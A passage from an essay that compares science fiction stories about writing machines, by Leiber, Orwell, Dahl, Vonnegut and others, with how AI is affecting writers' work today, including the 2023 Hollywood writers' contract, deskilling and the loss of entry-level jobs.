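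Leiber's fictional writers use their union to destroy the machines. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract under which AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, and studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. The agreement protects people who already have contracts with the studios, but it does little for freelance copywriters.

Brain contrasts a society where companies own the machines with an Australian community that shares them. The community's arrangement resembles Restrepo's suggestion of sharing the returns from computing power. No country has tried this on a scale that would replace people's wages.

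### What people do next

The guesses about editing were the most accurate. Orwell's Rewrite Squad and Knight's Norbert both tidy up what a machine has drafted, which is now a real and often badly paid job. Brain was right that software could direct low-paid staff step by step, as delivery apps do with couriers, but the mass unemployment he imagined has not happened. Vonnegut's labour corps has not appeared either. Governments have had no reason to create one while unemployment has been low, although that could change if robots take over physical work too.

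Leiber's writers, who have forgotten how to write, are an extreme case of deskilling. It is too early to tell whether he was right, because most people who write for a living in 2026 learned to do it before chatbots existed. The evidence will come from people who have never written without them.

These stories mostly leave out the case in which a company stops hiring beginners and no identifiable person loses a job. A story needs a character who suffers the loss. Unlike Dahl's starving writer, a graduate whose job was never advertised may not know whom to blame.

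### Whether science fiction got it backwards

The common complaint that science fiction got it backwards applies fairly to the best-known films and television series. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, Data paints and plays the violin, but nobody on his ship loses work to him. The detective in *I, Robot* assumes that robots cannot make art. *Her* and *Real Artists* are exceptions, but they came out in 2013 and 2017, more than half a century after Dahl's and Vonnegut's stories, and in *Her* a human, Theodore, still writes the letters.

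Film-makers had practical reasons to prefer robots. Actors can play them, and a cabinet that prints novels gives an audience little to watch. Even machines that do office work on screen tend to have bodies. In the short film *Tempbot* (2006), which Graham describes, a humanoid robot types and makes photocopies at a credit union, then becomes infatuated with the new human resources manager. Novelists and short-story writers did not have to give an audience something to watch, and they had a personal interest in machines that might take over their trade.

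The complaint therefore applies less to written fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls writing machines "one sf Prediction that has come true" and gives examples from 1726 to 2003. But a list of stories about writing machines leaves out those in which machines did other work. Čapek and Asimov usually gave their robots other jobs, and their robots are much more famous than Leiber's wordmills.

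Many of the stories also contain only half of the present fear, that machines will do the creative work and people will be left the menial jobs. Dahl doesn't say who cleans Knipe's offices, and Lem's poets don't take up manual work. Orwell is one of the few who included both halves, with a machine writing the songs and a woman singing them while she does the washing. He thought this happened because the people in charge preferred it, not because the machine was talented or the washing was too hard to automate.
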